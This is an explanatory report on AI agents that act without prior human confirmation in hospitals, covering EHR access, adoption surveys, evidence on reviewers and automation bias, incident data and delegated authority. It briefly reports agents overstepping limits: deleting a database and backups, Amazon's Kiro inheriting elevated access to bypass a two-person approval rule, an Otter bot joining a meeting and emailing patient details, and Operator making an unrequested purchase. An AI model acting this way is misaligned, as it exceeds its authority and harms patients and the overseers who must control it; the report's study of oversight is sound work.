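# AI Agents That Act Without Prior Confirmation in Healthcare: Authority, Reversibility, Handoffs and Stopping

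## AI agents in hospitals and clinics

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) to carry out a task over several steps, with little or no human direction between them. Hospitals, clinics and insurers have begun to use agents in clinical operations, which include scheduling, referrals, orders, refills, messages, discharge and prior authorisation (an insurer's agreement to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it). Some of these agents only inform staff. Others cancel appointments, message patients or change records, and some do so without confirmation, meaning no person has approved the specific action before it takes effect.

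### The agent loop

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes this loop as planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and then repeating these steps.

Suppose the task is to move a patient's clinic appointment. The model first produces a request to look up the existing booking. Software around the model sends that request to the booking system and returns the answer as text: Tuesday at nine, interpreter needed. The model then asks for free slots that have an interpreter, gets none for that week, and tries the week after. Nobody wrote this sequence down beforehand. In older automation a programmer would have had to foresee the interpreter. ("Planning" is shorthand.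 Reid and colleagues use the word for output that would count as planning if a person produced it, and they claim nothing about understanding.)

The model cannot operate a booking system by itself. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and the results back into input. A "scaffold" is further software that gives the model particular tools or a memory. Any approval checkpoint is in the harness, which can hold a proposed action until someone agrees to it. The same model may therefore need a person's approval to act in one hospital but not in another, depending on how the software around it is configured.

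Researchers also use the word "agent" more loosely. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four features: several steps in which earlier output shapes later steps, calls to outside tools, a memory of the task, or several modules with separate duties. It found that most of this research still takes place on benchmarks and in controlled tests. Such a loose definition becomes a problem when surveys ask executives whether they "use agents".

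### What an agent can reach

An AI agent's most important connection is to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital system that holds patients' records and through which clinicians place orders. Epic is the largest EHR supplier in the United States, with 43.7% of the acute-care market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic sells its own AI assistants: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. Its Agent Factory platform also lets hospitals build agents without writing code. Early adopters are using the platform, and Epic plans a wide release in 2027. In MedCity News's *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents*, an Epic vice president says a hospital can now redesign a whole process that spans scheduling, referrals and the patient portal, each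 of which once needed its own expert.

Agents are also starting to work outside the EHR. In October 2026 Epic launched Connectors, which lets its agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026). Other vendors are connecting their own agents to the EHR. PolyAI (2026), which makes voice agents, announced a direct link to Epic that lets patients of PDS Health, a group of more than 1,100 dental and medical offices, reschedule appointments. Agents can also reach pharmacies through the EHR, since it sends signed prescriptions electronically to the pharmacy's own system.

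Insurers have been the hardest to reach because much of prior authorisation runs on phone calls, faxes and separate web portals. Regulation is changing that. Most Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act insurers must offer standard interfaces for prior authorisation by January 1, 2027. Such interfaces are far easier for agents to use than fax machines, though the rule was not written for agents. TechTarget's *Health systems test real-time prior auths through Epic* (2026) reports that four health systems now use an interface that checks an insurer's requirements when a clinician places an order or staff book a visit.

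Many of the requests an agent makes through these connections only read information. A write action changes something outside the agent, such as a record, an order or a booking, or sends a message. Only write actions can hurt a patient directly.

### The path of a medication order

A hospital doctor decides that a patient with a chest infection should have amoxicillin, 500 milligrams by mouth every eight hours. The *Patient Safety Primer* of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality divides what follows into steps. At the ordering step, the doctor selects the drug, dose and frequency. If the order is on paper, a clerk or pharmacist must then read and transcribe it, a step that electronic ordering largely removes. At the dispensing step, a pharmacist checks the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs, then releases the right quantity in the right form. Amoxicillin is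 a penicillin, so the pharmacist should catch any recorded penicillin allergy at this step.

Administering the drug is the last step. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to have nursing or other personnel give every drug or supervise the person who does. The nurse typically takes the dose from an automated cabinet and scans barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband. ASHRM's *Medication Safety Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, lists what the nurse has to get right: medication, dose, time, route and patient.

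PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) defines a medication error as an error at any step along this path, whether someone does the wrong thing or omits the right one. An agent could act at any of these steps, and where its action takes effect determines how many human checks remain. If an agent orders the wrong dose, a pharmacist and a nurse can still catch it. If an agent wrongly deletes a penicillin allergy from the record, the pharmacist still checks the order, but against false information, so the order looks fine. If an agent messages a patient at home to take two tablets where the prescription says one, no professional checks the message before the patient sees it. Outpatient prescriptions fall between these extremes because the pharmacist is usually the last professional to see them.

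### Advising, drafting and acting first

Healthcare AI products do three rather different things, and vendors' descriptions often run them together.

Some agents only advise. Epic's "look-alike" feature compares a patient with similar cases in a research database, and clinicians used it 25,000 times in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare. The clinician decides whether to act on the result and makes any changes to the record.

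Other agents prepare drafts for approval. Epic's charting tool listens to the conversation between clinician and patient, writes a note, and prepares other documentation for the clinician to review. A drafted order likewise stays in the EHR without effect until someone signs it.

The remaining kind of agent acts without prior confirmation. At PDS Health, the agent changes a patient's appointment when the patient asks, and staff step in only when the caller needs more help. Utah has extended this approach to prescriptions, with pilots in which AI handles renewals.

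These labels fit actions better than products. One assistant might answer a question about a drug, draft a refill request and book the follow-up visit in a single conversation. Software doesn't have to be an agent to act without confirmation, since ordinary automated text reminders go out without anyone approving them. An agent, meanwhile, may run its loop twenty times to produce a draft that a nurse then discards. When an agent does act without confirmation, nobody has seen the action beforehand, even in outline, because it wasn't fixed in advance as a reminder is.

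### A discharge system

Hospital discharge is a good example of several agents working together, because it involves the record, the pharmacy, the insurer and the patient within a day or two. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) use a discharge system as their main illustration in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, alongside a scheme of authority tiers for what each agent may do. The system is a worked example on paper, with four parts.

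- A coordinating agent splits the work of preparing a patient for discharge among the other three agents. It also compares what they return, looks for conflicts it cannot resolve, and passes those to clinical staff.
- A medication agent reads the EHR and pharmacy records and reconciles them. In practice that means comparing what the patient took before admission, what the ward has been giving, and what the patient should take at home.
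- An insurer-and-scheduling agent deals with insurers' authorisation portals and with outpatient booking systems.
- An instructions agent drafts the document that tells the patient what to do after leaving.

When a patient goes home after a chest infection, the medication agent might find that the ward stopped a blood-pressure tablet that the pharmacy still lists as current, while the insurer-and-scheduling agent requests cover for home oxygen and looks for a follow-up appointment. The instructions agent needs results from both before it can write useful instructions. Hospitals can already buy similar teams of agents. In August, Hippocratic AI (2026) announced more than thirty "orchestrators", each a group of voice agents under a coordinating program. One of these orchestrators is aimed at preventing readmissions.

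### How far agents are in use

Estimates of how many health organisations run agents range from 3% to more than half.

The figures in widest circulation come from a survey of 250 US health leaders responsible for security and AI strategy. As Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios in *Health care's emerging risk*, 28% of their organisations have agentic AI in production and another 44% are piloting or testing it, while 72% of the leaders said that AI tools or agents are going into use without formal IT approval. Imprivata, a security vendor, commissioned the survey. It sells control over who and what can get into hospital systems, so the last figure is good for its business. The question was also broader than the headline. Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, gives the wording as "at least occasionally", and it covered AI tools of any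 kind. One unapproved transcription app would be enough. (That 28 and 44 also add up to 72 is a coincidence.)

An unapproved tool can still do damage. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

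Other surveys give very different totals. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* presents research from January 2026 in which 43% of respondents were piloting or testing agents and only 3% had them in live workflows. In November, Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) reported that 52.7% of 182 organisations had at least one live agentic workflow. Some of that gap is probably real growth over the year. But Black Book Research picked its panel deliberately and warns that the result is not a national rate. The surveys also differed in their respondents and questions, so the three figures can't be read as a trend.

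Autonomous and semi-autonomous agents appear to be much more common in administrative work than in clinical work. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* (2026) covers a survey of 226 executives by the investor Bessemer Venture Partners and the consultancy Bain. In that survey, 67% of respondents reported using such agents for billing and the rest of the revenue cycle, 49% for front-office work and 4% for clinical work. Imprivata's respondents reported that agents were involved in 33% of clinical workflows. The two surveys are compatible if "involved in" includes advising and drafting, which it plausibly does. The 4% figure seems the better guide to clinical use of agents that act on their own, though it may be too high because it includes semi-autonomous agents.

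Even administrative work is less automated than one would expect from these numbers. In a separate survey of leaders at 73 provider organisations, 72% said their staff still handle prior authorisations entirely by hand, according to NewsBreak's *Prior authorizations remain manual at most health systems despite widespread AI use*. The leaders blamed doubts about AI's accuracy more than its cost.

Accounts from individual health systems fit the same pattern. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, told Becker's Hospital Review early in 2026 that an agent sorts all its incoming IT trouble tickets, more than 150,000 in five months, and that agents in its call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. It said the ticket agent had saved 20,000 staff hours. If both figures cover the same months, the agent saved about eight minutes a ticket, which is plausible for reading a complaint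 and finding the right team. Northwestern Medicine reported success in administrative work, documentation and coding, but its vice president of information services said of high-stakes clinical work that "we're still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. In October, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) still included its digital chief among the executives naming AI uses they would not deploy.

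Administrative and clinical work are harder to separate than the survey categories suggest. Luma Health (2026) says that its agents now call or text patients before a colonoscopy at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and at Mile Bluff Medical Center, follow the hospital's protocol, and send clinical questions to a nurse. At Mile Bluff, by the company's count, half of patients prepare without a phone call from staff. A manager at the Arkansas hospital recalled that the nurses' calls had covered which medications to hold before the procedure. An agent that takes over the routine part of such a call has to recognise when the conversation is no longer routine.

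A hospital that lets an AI agent act without prior confirmation has four questions to settle. The first is which actions the agent may take on its own and who is entitled to allow them. The second is whether anyone can still undo the effect once the agent has moved a booking or sent a message. The third is what information and responsibility it passes on when it hands a task to another agent or to a nurse. The fourth is what makes the agent stop and what condition stopping leaves the patient in.

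## What human confirmation does and what is lost without it

To settle those questions, a hospital needs to know what it gives up when it drops confirmation. Confirmation means that a person approves each specific action in advance. A manager who switches on a rescheduling agent has approved a kind of action, but nobody has confirmed the cancellation of a particular patient's Tuesday appointment. A nurse who reviews an agent's message an hour after the patient received it hasn't confirmed it either.

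### Other forms of oversight

In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work, and the agent continues unless that person interrupts it. The person has to notice a problem and react before the action is complete, but an action can finish too quickly for that. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

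In review after the fact, a person reads a log of the agent's actions and may still be able to correct individual cases. A periodic audit examines a sample of past actions, perhaps every quarter, to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. An audit might show that 2% of cancellations were wrong, but by then other patients would have the appointments.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, uses "human in the loop" to mean that a person approves each action and "human on the loop" to mean that a person reads the log afterwards. It accepts reading the log afterwards only where actions are easy to reverse and too numerous to approve one by one, and where something reliably flags unusual ones before they do harm. A person must approve every clinical order and every change to a medication list, but approval is optional when an agent routes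 a message to a clinical queue or submits a low-risk prior authorisation. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* (Miura, Takahashi and Kubota, 2026) is stricter. It would require documented human review before any message reaches a patient, and would not let AI place orders at all.

Confirmation catches errors and also tells someone that the action is about to happen. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* uses "automation surprise" for a clinician's discovery that a message went out or a list changed without their direction, and treats it as a safety event even when the action was correct. The reviewer may also know things that are missing from the record. Miura and colleagues point to patients' preferences and the support they have at home. For example, a booking agent might choose an 8 a.m. slot that the receptionist knows is unsuitable because the patient's daughter drives him in and works nights.

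### The argument for dropping it

The argument against requiring confirmation is that reviewers are slow and approve nearly everything, so waiting for them delays care without making it safer. On this view, the hospital should let the agent act without approval.

Both premises describe something real, but the conclusion follows only if a reviewer who approves nearly everything catches almost no errors, and if nobody could organise the reviewing better.

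Careful review is slow. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, 1,000 drafts would take 75 hours. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In one of them, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Miura and colleagues call this checking work a "verification tax" and warn that it falls on doctors unless someone assigns and staffs it.

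Reviewers can also be very fast. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes someone who approves an order in under five seconds and is "technically in the loop". At that rate, the person could approve 1,000 actions in less than an hour and a half. The premise that review is slow is therefore in tension with the premise that reviewers approve everything with little scrutiny. Both can still be true if the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer rather than from the reviewer's reading. A refill that takes five seconds to approve can be held up for a whole weekend if nobody is at work to approve it.

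Clinicians leave most AI-drafted patient messages unused, so human reviewers don't always approve nearly everything they are shown. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% of the drafts at one health system and 20% at another. At a third, they used 17.5%, rising to 35.8% at follow-up, and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that uptake was low and nearly all drafts needed edits. This checking matters because in a simulated oncology study in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

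But a clinician who dislikes a draft can ignore it and write the reply herself, whereas an agent that has already found the slot and filled in the form needs only her approval. The closest equivalent to this kind of request in hospitals today, and the one with the longest record, is the medication alert.

### What medication alerts show

When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, the EHR may interrupt with a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, override rates for interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians who see enough false alarms get into the habit of overriding alerts and dismiss the true ones too.

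Still, an override isn't necessarily a mistake. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked patients' records for 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. Dismissing most of the others was presumably right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 heaviest overriders in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

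One study in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* counted 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. An override rate of 87% can therefore include many sensible decisions and some seriously negligent ones, and the rate doesn't distinguish them. Researchers haven't agreed on a better measure, and *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found no consistent way of measuring alert fatigue across the literature.

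### Why the approval rate is misleading

Approval rates have the same defect. In an illustrative case, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are wrong, and the reviewer never rejects a correct action.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors that take effect | Actions approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | No review |
| Catches a tenth of errors | 2 | 18 | 998 |
| Catches half | 10 | 10 | 990 |
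| Catches all | 20 | 0 | 980 |

If 20 of the 1,000 actions an agent proposes are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 approves 98% of the actions, and one who rejects only two of them approves 99.8%. Both appear to approve nearly everything, yet a reviewer who catches half of the errors spares ten patients a mistake, while one who catches a tenth spares two.

At a minute per action, the reviewing also takes almost 17 hours. That is 100 minutes for each error caught by the better of the two imperfect reviewers, and more than eight hours for each error caught by the worse one. Preventing an overdose is well worth 100 minutes of a nurse's time, but preventing a booking at the wrong branch of a clinic is not.

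The case for dropping confirmation gets stronger as agents improve. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who spends a minute on each action and catches half of the errors needs more than 33 hours, on average, to find one. Her attention will probably also decline. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will look less carefully at the next.

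### How many errors clinicians catch

Planting errors in documents lets researchers measure directly what share reviewers catch, because they know how many errors there are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the published figures for clinical documents. In one study, doctors reviewing AI-drafted text caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, which is an easier task. Catching half is therefore realistic for a careful reader who has the evidence, while catching a tenth is pessimistic but conceivable for someone clicking through a queue.

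Reviewers sometimes do much better. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

AI-written clinical notes contain errors for a human reviewer to catch. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a conversation. Two AI models then tried to refute every suspected error. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the 565 notes still had at least one failure, often in allergies or medications. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination. Clinicians who checked a sample upheld 32 of 33 findings. The failure rate depends heavily on the standard. On a subset of the notes, it ranged from 28% to 97% across the standards the researchers tried.

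A reviewer who sees an AI's answer may also judge less well than one who starts without it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

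The doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. These figures are averages over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from those three, the effect there was about twice as large. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the comparison group had sound AI advice, the trial doesn't show how the misled doctors would have done without AI.

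Other experiments also found that clinicians were less accurate when the AI was wrong. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment with larger drops. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the wrong ones, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation study with 20 radiology residents, also found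 that further training protected against the bias.

By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for copying in a real-world trial and found none. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about what doctors do when the AI is wrong, because nobody planted errors.

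Clinicians dismiss most alerts and ignore most drafted messages but follow bad diagnostic advice, which may be partly because diagnostic advice is harder to check. A doctor can see at a glance that a draft has the wrong tone, but checking a diagnosis means redoing the work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Effort probably matters too, since dismissing an alert and accepting a recommendation are both the easy option. Approving an agent's action is also the easy option, so the automation-bias trials seem a better guide to it than the evidence on alerts and drafted messages. But those trials tested diagnosis rather than approval of an agent's actions, and they included far more errors than a working agent should make.

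### A false diagnosis that passed review

Review can also fail for reasons other than automation bias. In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never been diagnosed with diabetes. Nolan (2025) first reported the case for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His general practice used Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health, to summarise incoming documents. The summary in his record left out the tonsillitis and instead described chest pain and breathlessness, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and type 2 diabetes. It also listed medications with their doses and gave the source as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City". The diabetes entry presumably led to the screening invitation.

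A person had reviewed this summary. Dr Matthew Noble, a representative of the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that the practice's medical summariser had spotted the mistake and started correcting it. The summariser was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee thought such errors were "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

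According to Noble, the reviewer was not too trusting, and the check failed because saving the wrong version was as easy as saving the right one. The case is better evidence that review needs a decent interface than that human review is worthless, as some take it to show. Such an interface might, for instance, stop anyone from filing the untouched draft after editing has begun. A nurse caught the error at a routine blood test the next day by questioning the diagnosis, asking the patient about it, and going through his notes with him. If the summary had led an agent to renew a prescription, instead of leading to an eye-screening invitation, the patient might have had less time to notice the error.

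### Better checks and fewer of them

Weak review is a reason to try improving it before abolishing it, and some evidence suggests that this works. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the six-case design with 72 AI-trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the assessments of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small, but the intervention is inexpensive.

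*From model failure to system harm* draws on recent work to list what a clinician needs for meaningful oversight: the knowledge to judge the output, enough attention to spare, the authority to refuse and a real chance to intervene. To address similar concerns, Miura and colleagues propose named reviewers (advanced practice nurses) with protected time, and rules for when to pass a case to a doctor. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes showing reviewers the agent's reasoning and tracking how often they refuse, since a refusal rate near zero may mean they are approving without checking. It could equally mean that the agent is good, as the table of reviewers shows. A hospital would learn more by adding a few known errors to the queue, as the researchers did in their trials.

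The other remedy is to ask less often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre that had been showing clinicians 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version better. Alerts that are narrow from the start can also be well accepted. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about certain painkillers that appears only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Prescribers accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts, far more than usual for interaction alerts, and 96% of those in emergency departments.

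The same 1,000 actions show how selective review of agents' actions could stop more errors in less time. Suppose a filter picks out 100 of them, including 15 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each and catches four errors in five will stop 12, in a little over eight hours. The reviewer who spent a minute on every action and caught half the errors stopped ten, in twice the time. These numbers are again invented, and the gain depends on how many of the errors the filter picks out.

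*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested automated filters on records of agents' clinical work that contained planted faults. A set of fixed rules detected 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models detected 87%, and the two together detected 97%. But language models often miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, even the best configurations caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions from clinical notes. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a second reader adds safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A filter built on the same model as the agent is therefore risky.

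Dropping confirmation is justified for actions where mistakes are minor, easy to reverse and rare, because a person's time is better spent elsewhere. It isn't justified in general, because reviewers who catch a quarter or half of the errors are preventing harm, and there are known ways to help them catch more.

### What 695 incidents show about approval

Experiments with planted errors test reviewers who have the output in front of them, while records of real failures show what happens when the approval step is missing or in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University assembled the largest relevant set of these records.

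They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They looked for entries that involved any of 98 agent products, carried an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against the linked news reports and excluded 255 that had no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction with people. The remaining 695 run from 2016 to 2026.

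The researchers built their categories from the incidents, starting with a random 200 and revising over more than sixteen rounds. An incident could fall under several of the 12 failure modes. They also coded incidents by how autonomous the system was. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each contribution the system made. In the 242 high-autonomy cases, the agent led, and people delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well.

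| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Of which high autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
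| Insufficient control | People can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or people | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
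| No effective repair | People can't undo the action or put the result right | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role over time | 56 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Access given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 54 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. The main finding is that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, which is decided by the organisation that deploys it. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and discovered that it had bought a dozen. He would have received only a list if the same model had been set up just to report.

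Wang and colleagues recognize that approval steps can fail. An agent can skip the step, or the step can be missing for the one operation that matters. People can start approving requests without checking them. An agent can also inherit the approver's authority. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and got past a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A hospital that lets an agent work under a doctor's login could defeat its own approval rule in the same way.

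The incidents can't show how common these problems are. Journalists report severe cases, consumer products and events in English-speaking countries more often than others, and hospitals that catch a failure internally rarely publicise it. When the researchers screened 280 of the records they had set aside, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed over 200 more, though all 23 fit the existing categories. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so some differences between the two levels may be due to newer products rather than greater autonomy.

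Incident databases do contain cases in which someone approved a wrong action, but almost none in which confirmation stopped one. When a nurse refuses a wrong action, nothing happens to the patient and nobody files a report. This is the databases' worst gap as evidence about confirmation.

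## What an agent may do on its own authority

When a hospital drops confirmation for some actions, someone entitled to decide must specify which ones. An agent has authority to take an action when a person or body with the power to allow it has done so. Hospitals can mistake three other things for authority: capability, which means the agent can perform the action at all; competence, which means it performs the action reliably well; and permission, which means the software lets the action through.

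The four are distinct even within a single task, such as changing a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests.

| Case | Capability | Competence | Permission | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot with no link to the EHR writes out dose changes and often gets them wrong | Yes | No | No | No |
| An agent has matched pharmacists' dosing in tests, but the hospital has neither connected nor approved it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
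| An appointment-reminder program runs under a doctor's login, which can change doses | No | No | Yes | No |
| The hospital and its regulators have approved an agent for small dose changes, but the vendor hasn't finished building it | No | No | No | Yes |

Only competence can't occur alone, since anything that does a task well can do it.

An agent is dangerous when it has the capability and permission to act but not the authority, because no technical control stops it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example from IT. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow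 that even when the request comes from someone outside the IT group.

Being right doesn't give an agent the authority to act. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use "misclosure" for cases where an output may be good but nobody has validly authorised the action, or the agent has broken another condition on it. They point out that the same words can be acceptable as a draft and forbidden as a sent message. The instruction "Notify the patient" might mean writing the message, sending it, or asking a nurse whether to send it.

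### The note-taking bot in Ontario

In 2024, an Otter bot joined an Ontario hospital's online meeting with a valid invitation but no authority to attend. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes how the bot gained access.

A physician left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of a recurring meeting about liver patients never removed him from the invitation. He had used his personal email address for the meeting, against hospital policy. In September 2024 he installed Otter, an AI transcription tool, on his own device. According to Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the tool can scan a user's calendar, join the meetings it finds there, transcribe them and share the results without the user doing anything.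 On September 23 it joined the liver meeting and recorded it without notice.

The hospital found out when participants received an email with a summary and access to the transcript. The transcript included the seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital told the 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. On December 17, almost three months after the meeting, the hospital notified five of the patients by letter; the other two had died.

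People can't delegate authority they don't have. The physician could let the transcription tool Otter read his calendar, but he couldn't authorize it to attend a hospital meeting, because his own right to attend had ended 15 months earlier. The hospital had never approved Otter either, and a more accurate transcript wouldn't have given it permission to be there.

The Commissioner's office recommended auditing whether departing staff lose access to calendar invitations as well as to hospital systems. It also recommended an online lobby in which the host admits each participant, a confirmation step that takes a few seconds. The office added that the hospital, as custodian of the information, should itself have asked Otter to delete it.

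### How medicine already delegates

People working in medicine could act without a new order each time long before AI agents existed. An opinion piece in Medical Device Network points out that healthcare already relies on protocols, permissions and defined scopes of practice.

A standing order is a clinician-approved rule that lets others act in defined circumstances. For example, under a flu vaccination policy that the hospital's physicians have approved, a nurse checks the patient for contraindications and gives the vaccine without a doctor's order for that patient. CMS requires that the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy approve standing orders, that the orders follow nationally recognised guidelines, and that the hospital review them regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also promptly sign the resulting entry in the record.

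Nurse-driven protocols leave more to judgement. The longer a urinary catheter stays in, the greater the risk of infection, and doctors sometimes forget that a patient has one. A typical protocol lists acceptable reasons for keeping a catheter, such as an obstruction. The nurse checks every day and removes the catheter when none of the reasons applies. If the case is unclear, the nurse calls the doctor.

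Pharmacists can have wider powers under a collaborative practice agreement. The doctor makes the diagnosis and refers the patient, and the written agreement lets the pharmacist start, adjust or stop particular drugs. In a warfarin clinic, for example, the pharmacist reads the latest blood test and changes the dose without asking anyone. State law determines what these agreements may cover.

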